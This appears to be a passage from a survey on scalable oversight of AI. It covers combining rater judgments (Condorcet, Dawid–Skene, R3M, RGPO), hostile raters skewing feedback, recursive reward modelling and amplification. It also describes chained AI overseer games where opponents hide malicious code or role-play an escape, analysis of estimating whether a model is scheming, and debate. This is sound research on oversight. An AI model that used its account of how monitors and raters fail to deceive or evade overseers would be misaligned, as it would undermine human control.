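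Adding ratings from ordinary users on other subjects did little to prevent the effect. Other people's ratings dilute a hostile user's influence only if they concern the same subject, and few people may rate answers about an obscure subject.

The experiments used small open models, and the effect was weaker on open-ended questions. Commercial developers may already filter out such feedback, but Hilel and colleagues could not test this. They recommend auditing user feedback, cleaning it before training and using preference-learning methods that tolerate hostile data, but they tested none of these defences. Removing unusual ratings would probably help only where enough honest users had rated similar answers. Users who sincerely reward flattery cause a different problem, which a later section covers.

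### The people who choose the raters

Even a strategyproof method only gives the developer the true preferences of the people it asked. A manager who wants the chatbot's answers at level 7 could take a group whose members want 2, 3 and 7 and add two more people who want 7. The median would then move to 7 without anyone lying, just as it did with the fake accounts.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists ideological motives and the way a platform hires its raters among the things that shape feedback. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that whoever decides how much each person's preferences count has power over the model, but they leave open who should decide. Ordinary training already involves such a decision, because it gives no weight to people outside the pool of raters. Neither work measures how often those who hold this power use it to steer a model.

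The people who write the rating guidelines may have even more influence. One strategic rater can change only their own ratings, but an instruction to prefer short answers could change everyone's. If honest raters follow it, their choices will agree, and no method that looks for unusual raters will detect the instruction's effect.

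## Combining many judgments and estimating who is reliable

A developer who can't be sure that any single rater is reliable can ask several people the same question and follow the majority. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters make independent errors and all have the same probability of being right, and that probability is above 50%, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) notes that this result "rests on a knife's edge". If the probability is even slightly below 50%, the majority's accuracy approaches zero as the group grows.

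In the example population of 70 careful, 20 guessing and 10 hostile supervisors, one person drawn at random is right 73% of the time. A majority of 11 people, with a new panel drawn for each question, is right about 95% of the time. If the developer keeps the same 11 people for every question, 95% is only the average across possible panels. About 9% of panels would include three or more hostile members. One such panel, with five careful, three guessing and three hostile members, would be right only 69% of the time.

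The gain also depends on errors being independent. The table shows the majority's accuracy in four groups whose members are each right 73% of the time.

| How errors are related | One person | Three | Eleven | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 73% | 82% | 95% | 100% |
| Everyone gives the same answer on 20% of questions | 73% | 80% | 91% | 95% |
| 20% of questions mislead most people | 73% | 78% | 80% | 80% |
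| Everyone always gives the same answer | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

In the second group, people might look up some answers on the same website. In the third, each person is right 85% of the time on ordinary questions but only 25% of the time on misleading ones. Asking more people makes the majority less accurate on the misleading questions, and a majority of 11 gets only 3% of them right. The same arithmetic applies to juries in debate experiments and to panels of AI judges, which later sections cover.

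### Weighting votes by reliability

If the developer knows how accurate each rater is, some votes should count for more. Suppose answers a and b are equally likely to be correct, and a rater who is right 90% of the time votes for a. That vote is nine times as likely if a is correct as if b is, so it multiplies the odds in favour of a by nine. A vote for b would divide them by nine. When errors are independent, the developer can combine all the votes by multiplying. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a rater who is right with probability p gets the weight

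log(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. No other way of combining independent votes is more accurate.

The weight is about 2.2 for a careful supervisor and 0 for a guesser. Someone who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.2, so when they vote for a, that is evidence for b. A hostile supervisor who always reverses the truth would have an infinitely negative weight, because the developer could always be right by doing the opposite of what they recommend. In the panel that was right 69% of the time, the five careful members alone would be right 99% of the time, and the developer could be right 100% of the time by identifying one hostile member and reversing their votes.

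Hostile supervisors who find out that the developer reverses their votes can vote for the right answer, so that the developer counts their votes against it. Giving their votes zero weight loses some information but is safer, because their votes then can't affect the result.

The weights don't have to be precise. Abramowitz and colleagues describe five experts, three of whom are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. A simple majority is right 82% of the time. With the best weights, the strongest expert outweighs the other four together, so the group is right 90% of the time. They then imagine a chair who is right only 60% of the time and judges the experts by how often they agree with the chair. This chair would estimate the best expert's accuracy at 58% instead of 90%, yet with the resulting weights the group is still right 89.8% of the time. This works because the chair ranks the experts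 correctly and knows that all of them are better than chance. A chair who is right less than half the time would give every good expert a negative weight.

In simulations where each person's accuracy lay between 50% and 100%, adding a chair to assess three experts raised the group's accuracy from 84% to 88%, but adding more chairs brought no further gain. When individual accuracies were evenly spread and could fall below 50%, making one member of a group of five or eleven the chair usually made the group less accurate than a simple majority vote. A developer who promotes a rater to assess the others therefore needs some evidence that this rater is better than chance.

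### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Usually nobody knows how accurate the raters are. The developer could count each rater's mistakes if they knew the right answers, but finding those answers by weighting the votes requires knowing the raters' accuracy. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the answers and the raters' accuracy together. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from several recorded answers.

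Suppose five raters answer six questions.

| Question | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | a | a | b | a |
| 2 | b | b | b | a | b | b |
| 3 | a | a | a | b | b | a |
| 4 | b | b | a | b | a | b |
| 5 | b | b | a | a | b | b |
| 6 | a | a | b | b | b | b |

A simplified version of the algorithm, with one accuracy figure per rater, works as follows:

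1. Treat the majority's answers as correct for now.
2. Count how often each rater matches them. Raters 1 and 2 match five times, rater 3 four times, and raters 4 and 5 three times. With so few questions, it helps to add one imaginary match and one imaginary miss to each count, which gives estimated accuracies of 75%, 63% and 50%.
3. Use these accuracies to weight the votes. Raters 1 and 2 get a weight of 1.1 each, rater 3 gets 0.5, and the other two get 0. On question 6, a now leads b by 2.2 to 0.5, so the probability that a is correct is 84%.
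4. Count the matches again using these probabilities. A rater who chose a on question 6 gets 0.84 of a match, and one who chose b gets 0.16.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The estimated accuracies settle at about 86% for raters 1 and 2, 50% for rater 3 and 38% for raters 4 and 5. The algorithm then assigns a 99% probability to a being the right answer to question 6, although three of the five raters chose b.

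It reached this result because raters 1 and 2 always agree with each other, and usually at least one other rater agrees with them. They may both be careful, or they may both be copying from the same chatbot. The table of votes would be the same in either case.

The full algorithm also estimates how often each answer is the correct one, and replaces the single accuracy figure with a "confusion matrix", a table showing how often a rater gives each possible answer for each correct answer. This table can describe a rater who recognises nearly every harmful reply but also calls many harmless ones harmful. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the original model one of the most influential in crowdsourcing.

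This extra detail matters when some answers are harder to recognise than others. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares three ways of combining votes in a simulation with 12 annotators and three votes per item. When five annotators were experts and seven were mediocre, a majority vote and a vote weighted by reliability both recovered 85.4% of the right labels, and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7%. In a second population, two annotators were hostile and errors depended on the right answer. There, the first two methods recovered 79.4% and Dawid–Skene 88.1%. Weights often make little difference with three votes, because they change the result only if one person outweighs the other two combined or has a negative weight.

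Each round of the algorithm makes the observed votes at least as probable as before. But it can settle on an explanation that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting point.

### Reliability in comparisons

For comparisons between outputs, the equivalent of an accuracy figure is the number β introduced earlier. The probability that rater j prefers output a to output b is

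P(a preferred to b by rater j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_j(r(a) − r(b))))

where r(a) and r(b) are scores that all raters share. A developer can estimate the scores and every rater's β together. Unlike in the table above, the raters don't all have to judge the same pairs, because the reward model connects their comparisons.

The developer cannot determine the signs from the choices alone, however many votes they collect. A rater with a β of 1 chooses a over b 90% of the time if a's score is 2.2 higher than b's, and a rater with a β of −1 does the same if a's score is 2.2 lower. Reversing the sign of every β and every score therefore changes none of the predictions. In the example population, the votes fit equally well whether 70 people are usually right and 10 are always wrong, or 70 are usually wrong and 10 are always right.

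Dawid–Skene has the same ambiguity, and starting from the majority vote resolves it by assuming that the majority is usually right. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for comparisons. Its method, TriTrust, learns a β for each rater while training the reward model, so that training can use, ignore or reverse that rater's choices. All scores start at zero and all raters start with equal trust, so the first updates follow whichever side has more raters. The method then evaluates each rater against the resulting ranking. In simulations where reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones, it found the right sign for β about 99% of the time. It also trained better policies than three earlier methods on four simulated robot tasks.

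The developer could instead fix the sign with a few comparisons whose answers are known. This relies on a weaker assumption than a reliable majority, but hostile raters must not be able to recognise these comparisons, as with other test questions.

Doubling every score and halving every β also leaves the predictions unchanged. This second ambiguity is mostly harmless because the ranking of outputs stays the same, but a developer can't say how reliable a rater is in absolute terms without knowing the size of at least one gap between scores.

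### Choosing whom to ask

Estimates of β can also help a developer decide who should judge the next comparison. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most reliable rater isn't always the best choice, because mistakes carry information about how far apart two outputs are in quality.

Suppose one rater has a β of 4 and another, noisier rater has a β of 1. If the better output leads by 2.2, the first rater chooses it more than 99.9% of the time, and would do so almost exactly as often if it led by 3. The second rater chooses it 90% of the time when the lead is 2.2 and 95% when it is 3, so this rater's choices help to distinguish the two gaps. Measured by Fisher information, one answer from the noisier rater is about 37 times as informative about a gap of 2.2. For a gap of 0.4, the more reliable rater's answer is about nine times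 as informative.

Barnett and colleagues tested this with 21 simulated raters whose β values ranged from 0 to 4. Their method mostly asked reliable raters at first, to find out which options were better, and then noisier ones, to find out by how much. It learned the scores more accurately than a method that always asked the most reliable rater.

The method requires each β in advance and assumes that people make more mistakes when outputs are close in quality. If raters make mistakes at a constant rate because their attention lapses, as Christiano and colleagues suspected, the method will underestimate the difference in quality.

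*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also accounts for the cost of asking a supervisor and lets the system choose not to ask. In one simulation, a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are most relevant. One professor is very accurate, one is barely better than chance and one answers at random. A system that chose which professor to ask earned more reward than one that got a random professor each time, and the second system typically failed to find the best conference.

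Both studies assume that a rater is equally reliable on every subject. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets reliability vary by subject. It chooses comparisons and raters together, picking the combination that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward model. Its estimates were more accurate than those of methods that select only raters or only comparisons.

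Freedman and colleagues warn that reliability estimates could be biased against people with certain educational or cultural backgrounds, and that the system would then ask them too rarely. This bias could persist, because people who get fewer questions have fewer chances to show that the estimate was wrong.

### Two methods for training language models

The method that Bukharin and colleagues published in 2024, called R3M, doesn't need to know who made each comparison. It assumes that most labels are right and a few are badly wrong. Each comparison i gets its own correction δ_i, so that the probability of the rater's actual choice, a over b, becomes

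1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b) + δ_i)))

Training adds a penalty of λ × |δ_i|, which keeps most corrections at zero.

In ordinary training, the strength of a choice's pull on the reward model is one minus the probability the model gave that choice, so a choice given 10% has a pull of 0.9. R3M's corrections in effect cap this pull at λ. With λ set to 0.5, the cap changes the example population's score gap about as much as the method of Mandal and colleagues, which sets aside the least likely 10% of choices. R3M also shares that method's weakness of treating unusual tastes like hostile votes.

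Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M learns the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, for example from 100 in 10,000 labels to 1,000 in a million. A fixed share of hostile raters breaks this condition. If 10% of labels are always wrong, the upper bound on the error stops shrinking no matter how much data the developer collects.

R3M was tested on three simulated robots with three kinds of mistake: more errors on close comparisons, too much attention to the end of a clip, and reversed choices on the clearest comparisons. It did better than ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings, though results often varied a lot between runs. When the clearest comparisons were reversed at the highest rate, one robot earned only 21% of the reward it could have earned with the true reward function, compared with 9% under ordinary training.

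They also trained a language model, Llama 2, on existing human preference data. An AI judge compared the model's replies from before and after this training.

| Training method | Wins in dialogue | Wins in summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| The same, after removing suspect labels | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| The same, with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Each figure comes from 800 prompts, so chance could shift it by about three points either way. R3M applied a correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels. These percentages depend on λ, so they aren't estimates of how many labels are wrong.

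*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026) estimates how reliable raters are instead of correcting single labels. Its method, RGPO, applies Dawid–Skene to votes for the first answer, the second or a tie. It drops the pairs that the algorithm classifies as ties, then gives each remaining pair more weight in training the more its reliable raters agree. The difference is modest. With the paper's default setting, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.50.

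The main tests used MultiPref, the dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. The researchers trained Llama 3 on it in several ways and measured how often the resulting models beat GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests.

| How the researchers used the votes | Wins on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Everyone's vote counts equally | 43.7% |
| The same, without votes that raters marked as unsure | 45.2% |
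| Pairs weighted by agreement, without Dawid–Skene labels | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels, without weighting the pairs | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 46.6% |

RGPO's gain over equal votes was statistically significant, but some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Removing the 4% of votes that raters had marked as unsure gave about half the gain and required no estimate of reliability. With a stronger starting model, Qwen2.5, RGPO lowered the score from 78.2% to 77.1%, although it helped on other tests.

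The improvement may come partly from discarding disputed pairs. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who gave each rating, so the researchers treated a rating's position in the list as if it identified a person. RGPO still raised the Arena-Hard score from 35.0% to 36.7%, which suggests that some of its benefit doesn't depend on knowing who is reliable. Since raters mostly disagree over style, dropping disputed pairs also removes evidence of what the minority wants.

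Some of the reliability scores were themselves unreliable. The lowest scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had judged very few pairs.

### When a correct minority looks unreliable

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that Dawid–Skene assumes each rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters' errors are independent given the right answer. All methods that estimate reliability without known answers also need most of the information to support the right answers. These assumptions cannot safely be relied on in oversight. The committees and the language model that Shi and colleagues studied made the same mistakes far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

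Shared errors make a group look more certain than it should be. In the earlier example of three raters who secretly use the same chatbot, each is right 85% of the time and gets a weight of 1.7. Their combined weight of 5.2 implies that they are right 99.5% of the time. Two careful raters who disagree with them have a combined weight of 4.4, so the three outvote them. If the developer counted the chatbot once, the two careful raters would outweigh it by 4.4 to 1.7.

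A developer can look for copying by checking how often pairs of raters agree. Two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% of questions with two possible answers, so a pair that agrees on 98% probably shares a source. This check can't reveal an error that every rater makes, because their answers all match.

Combining judgments works worst when only a minority of raters is correct. Suppose ten people compare pairs of programs, and in 20% of the pairs the more attractive program has a hidden security flaw. Three of the raters are security engineers, who choose the better program 90% of the time on both kinds of pair. The other seven are just as good on ordinary pairs but miss the security flaws, so on those pairs they choose the flawed program 90% of the time. The group's verdict is nearly always right on ordinary pairs and nearly always wrong on flawed ones.

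| | Real accuracy | Agreement with the group's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineers | 90% | about 74% |
| Everyone else | 74% | about 90% |

A method that learns reliability from agreement wrongly treats the engineers as less reliable than the other raters, giving each engineer a weight of about 1.0 and each other rater 2.2. If two engineers and one other rater judge a flawed pair, a simple majority would usually reject the flawed program. The weighted vote accepts it because the one rater who missed the flaw outweighs the two engineers who found it.

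Letting reliability vary by subject makes this worse. The engineers agree with the group on only 10% of the flawed pairs, so a model with a separate β for security would give them a negative β there and count their warnings as evidence that the program is safe. The sign of β has to be determined separately for each subject, and a majority that is reliable on ordinary code doesn't determine it for security.

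The other methods don't protect the engineers' judgments either. R3M would treat their choices on flawed pairs as outliers and limit their effect. When both experts in MultiPref oppose both crowdworkers, the votes on that pair don't show which side is right, so RGPO must either drop the pair as a tie or follow the side that agreed with the group more often on other pairs.

Testing the judges on security questions with known answers would expose the mistake quickly. On ten pairs with known flaws, an engineer would get about nine right and each of the others about one. An average score over all subjects would also put the engineers first, but it would hide that the other seven are worse than chance on security. To write the security test, the developer has to suspect that security is a separate subject and find someone who can recognise the flaws.

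## Recursive reward modelling: how errors build up from level to level

When very few raters can recognise a certain kind of flaw, a developer can try to train an AI assistant to point it out. Recursive reward modelling repeats this step, with each assistant helping people give the feedback that trains the next. The final judgment then depends on everyone who trained one of the assistants, and on whether anyone at a later level catches their mistakes.

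### Trees of judgments

Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which each manager only has to evaluate the people directly below, with help from other teams. They write that if every employee is "very competent" at their job, such a company could do work that no single person could evaluate. The list of things to evaluate must also be complete. If nobody checks a program for security, training can make it less secure even if every judgment people make is correct. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what is missing.

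Iterated amplification builds a similar tree out of questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it as a loop:

1. A person receives a hard question and asks an AI model several simpler subquestions.
2. The person combines the model's answers into an answer to the original question.
3. The model learns to give that answer directly.
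4. The person uses the improved model to answer harder questions.

To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how they choose subquestions and combine answers, then generates the training data. If all goes well, the result approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of that person.

Copies of one person share all of that person's blind spots, but a team of different people may disagree about values. For example, comparing two designs for a city's transit system requires estimating cost and reliability, and also deciding how much disruption now is acceptable in exchange for cheaper maintenance later. If different people handle different branches of the comparison, they may make such tradeoffs differently, and the final answer may not follow anyone's values consistently.

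Christiano and colleagues assume that a person can coordinate several copies of the model to do at least slightly better than one copy alone. They expect this to be easier than running a human organisation, because the copies have no conflicting preferences or office politics. But the people who train the copies may have conflicting preferences and office politics.

A hand-written algorithm chose the subquestions for the five tasks in the experiments, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and no people took part. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions and combine answers, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. On the task for which the paper reports accuracy by depth, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level, because a right answer requires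 several right subanswers.

### Forty judgments

Suppose a question has three subquestions, each of those has three more, and each of those has three again. Answering all of them takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 judgments. If each judgment fails 2% of the time and any failure spoils the result, the final answer is right about 45% of the time (0.98^40).

If three people make each judgment independently and the majority decides, each judgment fails only about 0.12% of the time, and the final answer is right about 95% of the time. If the three people share all their mistakes, the final answer's accuracy stays at 45%. If they share half of them, it is 66%.

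An error rate of 2% is optimistic. In the example population of 70 careful, 20 guessing and 10 hostile supervisors, a majority vote of 11 is correct about 95% of the time, so 40 such majorities are all correct only 13% of the time. Raising that 13% above 90% would take 33 people per judgment, or 1,320 individual votes for one answer. Debate is meant to avoid most of this work by having a person check only one branch of the tree.

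These figures assume that nobody notices wrong subanswers. The next table shows what happens if the person one level up catches and corrects some of them, without ever rejecting a right one. Each person still makes their own mistakes 2% of the time.

| Wrong subanswers caught | Final answer wrong, three levels | Final answer wrong, very many levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 100% |
| Half | 15% | 77% |
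| 80% | 4% | 5% |

Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes grow or fade along the chain. In this example, mistakes fade if people catch more than two-thirds of the wrong subanswers and grow if they catch fewer. The threshold is two-thirds because each question relies on three subanswers, any of which can be wrong. With more subquestions per question, people would have to catch a larger share.

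The algorithm in Christiano and colleagues' experiments had checks of this kind. In the shortest-route task, it tested whether the proposed next stop was connected to the current one, and returned a question mark if it wasn't. There is no equally easy way to test whether a summary has captured the point of a chapter.

### Errors that become part of an assistant

Mistakes that raters make while training an assistant can affect everyone who uses the assistant, whereas a person's mistake in a tree of questions spoils one answer.

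Suppose raters compare two reports on a program with a security flaw. The longer report mentions the flaw, and the shorter one says the program looks fine. Thirty percent of the raters understand the flaw and choose the longer report 90% of the time. The rest find the shorter report easier to read and choose it 80% of the time. As a result, 59% of choices favour the report that leaves out the flaw, and the reward model scores it about 0.4 higher. If the assistant originally wrote the two kinds of report equally often, and the penalty for moving away from the original model is weak (τ = 0.1 in the earlier formula), the trained assistant leaves out such flaws 97% of the time.

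Raters at the next level use these reports to judge programs. Even if they are all careful, honest and good at weighing the faults they read about, they may still approve insecure programs. Asking 11 of them instead of one hardly helps, because they all rely on the same assistant. The developer could have seen the 59/41 split among the first group of raters, but no longer has that warning at the next level, where the raters agree with each other.

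Leike and colleagues suggest using several agents, or training agents to look for and counteract such mistakes. Several agents would help here only if training didn't reward all of them for short reports. The developer could also have some raters judge programs without the assistant's report and compare their judgments with those of raters who see it. But if the raters without the report can't find the flaw, the comparison won't reveal what the report left out.

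### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano was already working on the problem of accumulating errors in 2016. If a system combines ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of being bad, the combination has about a 10% chance of being bad. Christiano called reducing this risk "reliability amplification" and proposed a form of voting to do it. Three agents discuss what to do, each proposes an action, and each approves any number of the proposals. The system then picks at random among the proposals with the most approval.

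If each of three agents goes wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, two or more go wrong together only about 0.12% of the time. When just one goes wrong, the other two will ideally recognise each other's proposals as sound. If they can't do this better than chance, the system in effect picks one of the three proposals at random, and the failure rate stays at 2%.

Recognising a sound proposal is harder than counting votes for a or b, because there may be many good answers. Christiano gives the example of an agent that chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers cannot agree on one, no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1%. If the group adopts one agent's long plan and that agent fails halfway through, the others may not know how to continue it. Discussion also leaves each agent less time to think about its own proposal.

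The proposal assumes that the agents have roughly equal abilities, since a bad agent much cleverer than the others could suggest something whose harm they can't see. Human panels may not meet this condition. In the example population, the hostile supervisors are also the most competent.

As with any majority vote, the group also does worse than a single agent on questions that each agent usually gets wrong.

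### Security amplification

Christiano proposed "security amplification" for such inputs. It aims to make it harder for an attacker to find an input on which the system fails, mainly by dividing up each input so that nobody sees all of it.

Suppose an argument would persuade almost any reader to approve a dangerous program. Under this scheme, nobody reads the whole argument. One person judges whether a conclusion follows from two premises, another checks one of the premises, and others decide how these judgments fit together. An attacker would therefore need an argument that still works when people judge its parts separately.

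The scheme requires the smallest questions to be safe. Christiano felt fairly confident that 100 million random questions would contain none that could corrupt a thoughtful researcher briefed on the known dangers. Most raters have no such briefing, and much simpler questions might mislead some of them.

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that the overall approach was doomed. Half the money went to Wei Dai, who argued that people lose some abilities when they work in small pieces. For example, a bilingual person translates a sentence partly by intuition and can't reproduce that skill by answering questions about single words. Dai argued that people also rely on intuition to understand what a user wants, so a group whose members see only fragments would take requests too literally. Christiano accepted that the group would lose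 some abilities, but hoped that it could learn to use outside sources, such as a dictionary or a human expert. Dai replied that learning from outside experts raises the same problem, because large pieces expose the group's members to attack and small pieces leave out what the group needs to know.

Another $3,000 went to a commenter called eric_langlois, who argued that a system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. Hackers can sometimes take over a program without changing its code, by making it run harmless fragments of that code in a harmful order. An input might steer a group of people in a similar way, even if no individual does anything wrong. The attack may also be harder for the group to notice if each person sees only a fragment.

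Christiano later wrote that dividing up the input could not work on its own, but still thought the basic approach plausible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected more broadly in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He saw no concrete version in which all the parts worked at once, and thought Christiano's answers to some objections made other difficulties worse.

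### Tests with people

Ought, a research organisation, studied whether people can solve hard problems when each of them sees only a small part, an approach it called "factored cognition". In an experiment published in 2020, participants judged arguments about film reviews, each seeing one step of an argument without the review or the other steps. This exposed some invalid arguments, but participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, so the procedure was unreliable even for short arguments.

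In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used a similar division of work to summarise whole novels. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the entire book. People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two model-written summaries. Without the lower-level summaries, they would have had to read the whole book first, making each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

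Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries. If a chapter summary contained a false claim that a character had died, a rater at the next level would have had reason to reward the model for repeating it.

For the final evaluation, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the models' summaries was better. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but the model's summaries were significantly worse on average.

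The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries produced at any single stage. Wu and colleagues explain that the final summary contains the errors from every level. They generally found that further training on the original passages improved the summaries one level up, although they didn't measure this systematically. Training on the full tree worked about as well as training on only its first part. The last large model they trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

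This is good evidence that errors accumulate, but it doesn't show how many came from the raters and how many from the model. A reader can trace a statement back through the tree to the original passage, but will only do so if they suspect it's wrong. Today's models can take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the tree to summarise one, but raters still need many hours to read the novel.

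### Several levels of AI overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a chain of AI overseers would succeed. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger model still. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each step.

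They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. In one, the opponent hid a malicious function in a program. In another, it role-played an escape from an AI company. The other two were debate and Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a killer among them. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as overseer and opponent, using the Elo system from chess:

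P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

They also estimated how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. For a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they put the chance of success at 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. The chances were lower for stronger final models.

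A developer can divide the 400 points into smaller steps, which makes each contest easier but requires more of them. The table applies the formula to an invented game in which every point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. The overseer may also have a head start, meaning a higher rating than an equally capable opponent.

| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
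|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Without an advantage, the overseer is more likely to lose than win each contest, and extra steps only add chances to fail. Even with a large advantage, two steps do slightly better than four. Finding tasks on which overseeing is easier than deceiving therefore matters more than dividing the chain into many steps.

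In the debate experiments, more capable models were generally better judges but not more successful debaters, which helps explain debate's higher figure. In the code game, general ability helped the opponent more than it helped the overseer. Engels and colleagues note that the malicious functions were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to humans, and that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the trends may not hold for much stronger ones.

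No person acted as overseer in these games. In a real chain, people would have to decide whether to trust the first overseer. If those people were right 73% of the time, the 52% for debate would fall to 38%.

### Judgments on which experts disagree

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which researchers at UK AISI published in May 2026, questions whether dividing up a task always leaves judgments that people can make. It considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether their successors are safe. The research has to produce an estimate of how likely the next agent is to be "scheming", or pursuing a hidden goal. The argument doesn't depend on the research agents sabotaging their work.

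1. The estimate depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong.
2. Dividing up such a task leaves some subtasks of the same kind. For example, someone must decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next agent, and experts may disagree.
3. Current oversight methods assume that one person can judge every subtask clearly and correctly.
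4. Even if people judge every subtask well, they can combine the results correctly only if they know which of them could be wrong for the same reason.
5. In many sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, the developer might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

An invented example shows how much the fourth step can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next agent is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent is safe. If the papers are independent, they reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and a scheming agent would produce the same results as a safe one. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, even if every paper reports its experiment accurately.

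Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the problem, since a group of results can depend on each other even when no two are correlated. A developer could instead rely on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them.

Supporters of decomposition can reply that it only has to improve on judging the whole task at once. According to the paper, decomposition is useful as long as people judge each subtask more accurately than the main task. It also lets a developer see where experts disagree and spend more effort there. Suppose 36 of the 40 judgments are routine and wrong only 0.1% of the time, while experts are right only 80% of the time on the other four. With one expert per judgment, the final answer is right about 40% of the time. If 11 independent experts decide each of the four hard judgments by majority vote, the final answer is right about 92% of the time, and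 the total number of judgments rises from 40 to 80.

This reply works when experts make different mistakes. It is much weaker when a whole field shares an untested assumption, because the 11 experts could then agree and all be wrong. Such an assumption might be about whether results from small models apply to far more capable ones.

Engineers who assess the safety of other technologies can partly solve the problem of combining evidence by mapping which results depend on which assumptions, in a diagram called a Bayesian belief network. In the example of the ten papers, the map would show the shared theory only if someone had recognised it as an assumption. A very cautious developer could count all ten papers as one, but the estimated probability of scheming would then be 33%, which is too high to justify releasing anything.

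It is still unknown whether the subtasks of safety research are easier to judge than the research as a whole. The paper suggests studying oversight methods on tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't, including tasks that require people to combine correlated evidence.

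## What the theory of debate assumes about the judge

In the earlier example, where an answer depends on 40 judgments, debate would let a person check only the one on which the two AI systems end up disagreeing. Theorists have proved that this one check can be enough, given certain assumptions about the judge.

### The original argument

Irving and colleagues based debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

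1. A judge can correctly settle a disagreement if it is small enough.
2. If one debater lies, the other can find the flaw and narrow the debate down to a disagreement where the judge will see it.
3. The judge rules against a debater caught in a lie, so each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible.
4. Training the systems against each other brings them close to this best strategy.
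5. The trained systems are about as capable as systems trained without debate.

The first three steps depend most directly on the judge, who must answer the final question correctly and recognise a flaw when a debater points it out. The judge must also accept true premises that neither debater disputes, since there isn't time to establish them in a short debate. People don't always meet these requirements. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

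A debate can settle a question that would take the judge too long to answer alone, such as how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000. The correct answer is 168. Suppose one AI debater, Alice, says 170. She must then split the 170 between the two halves of the range, so her count for at least one half must be false. The other debater, Bob, points to a false count, and Alice has to split that one in the same way. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

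With perfect debaters, the same approach works for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The original proposal uses this result as a mathematical analogy for debate, with an algorithm that makes no mistakes in place of the human judge.

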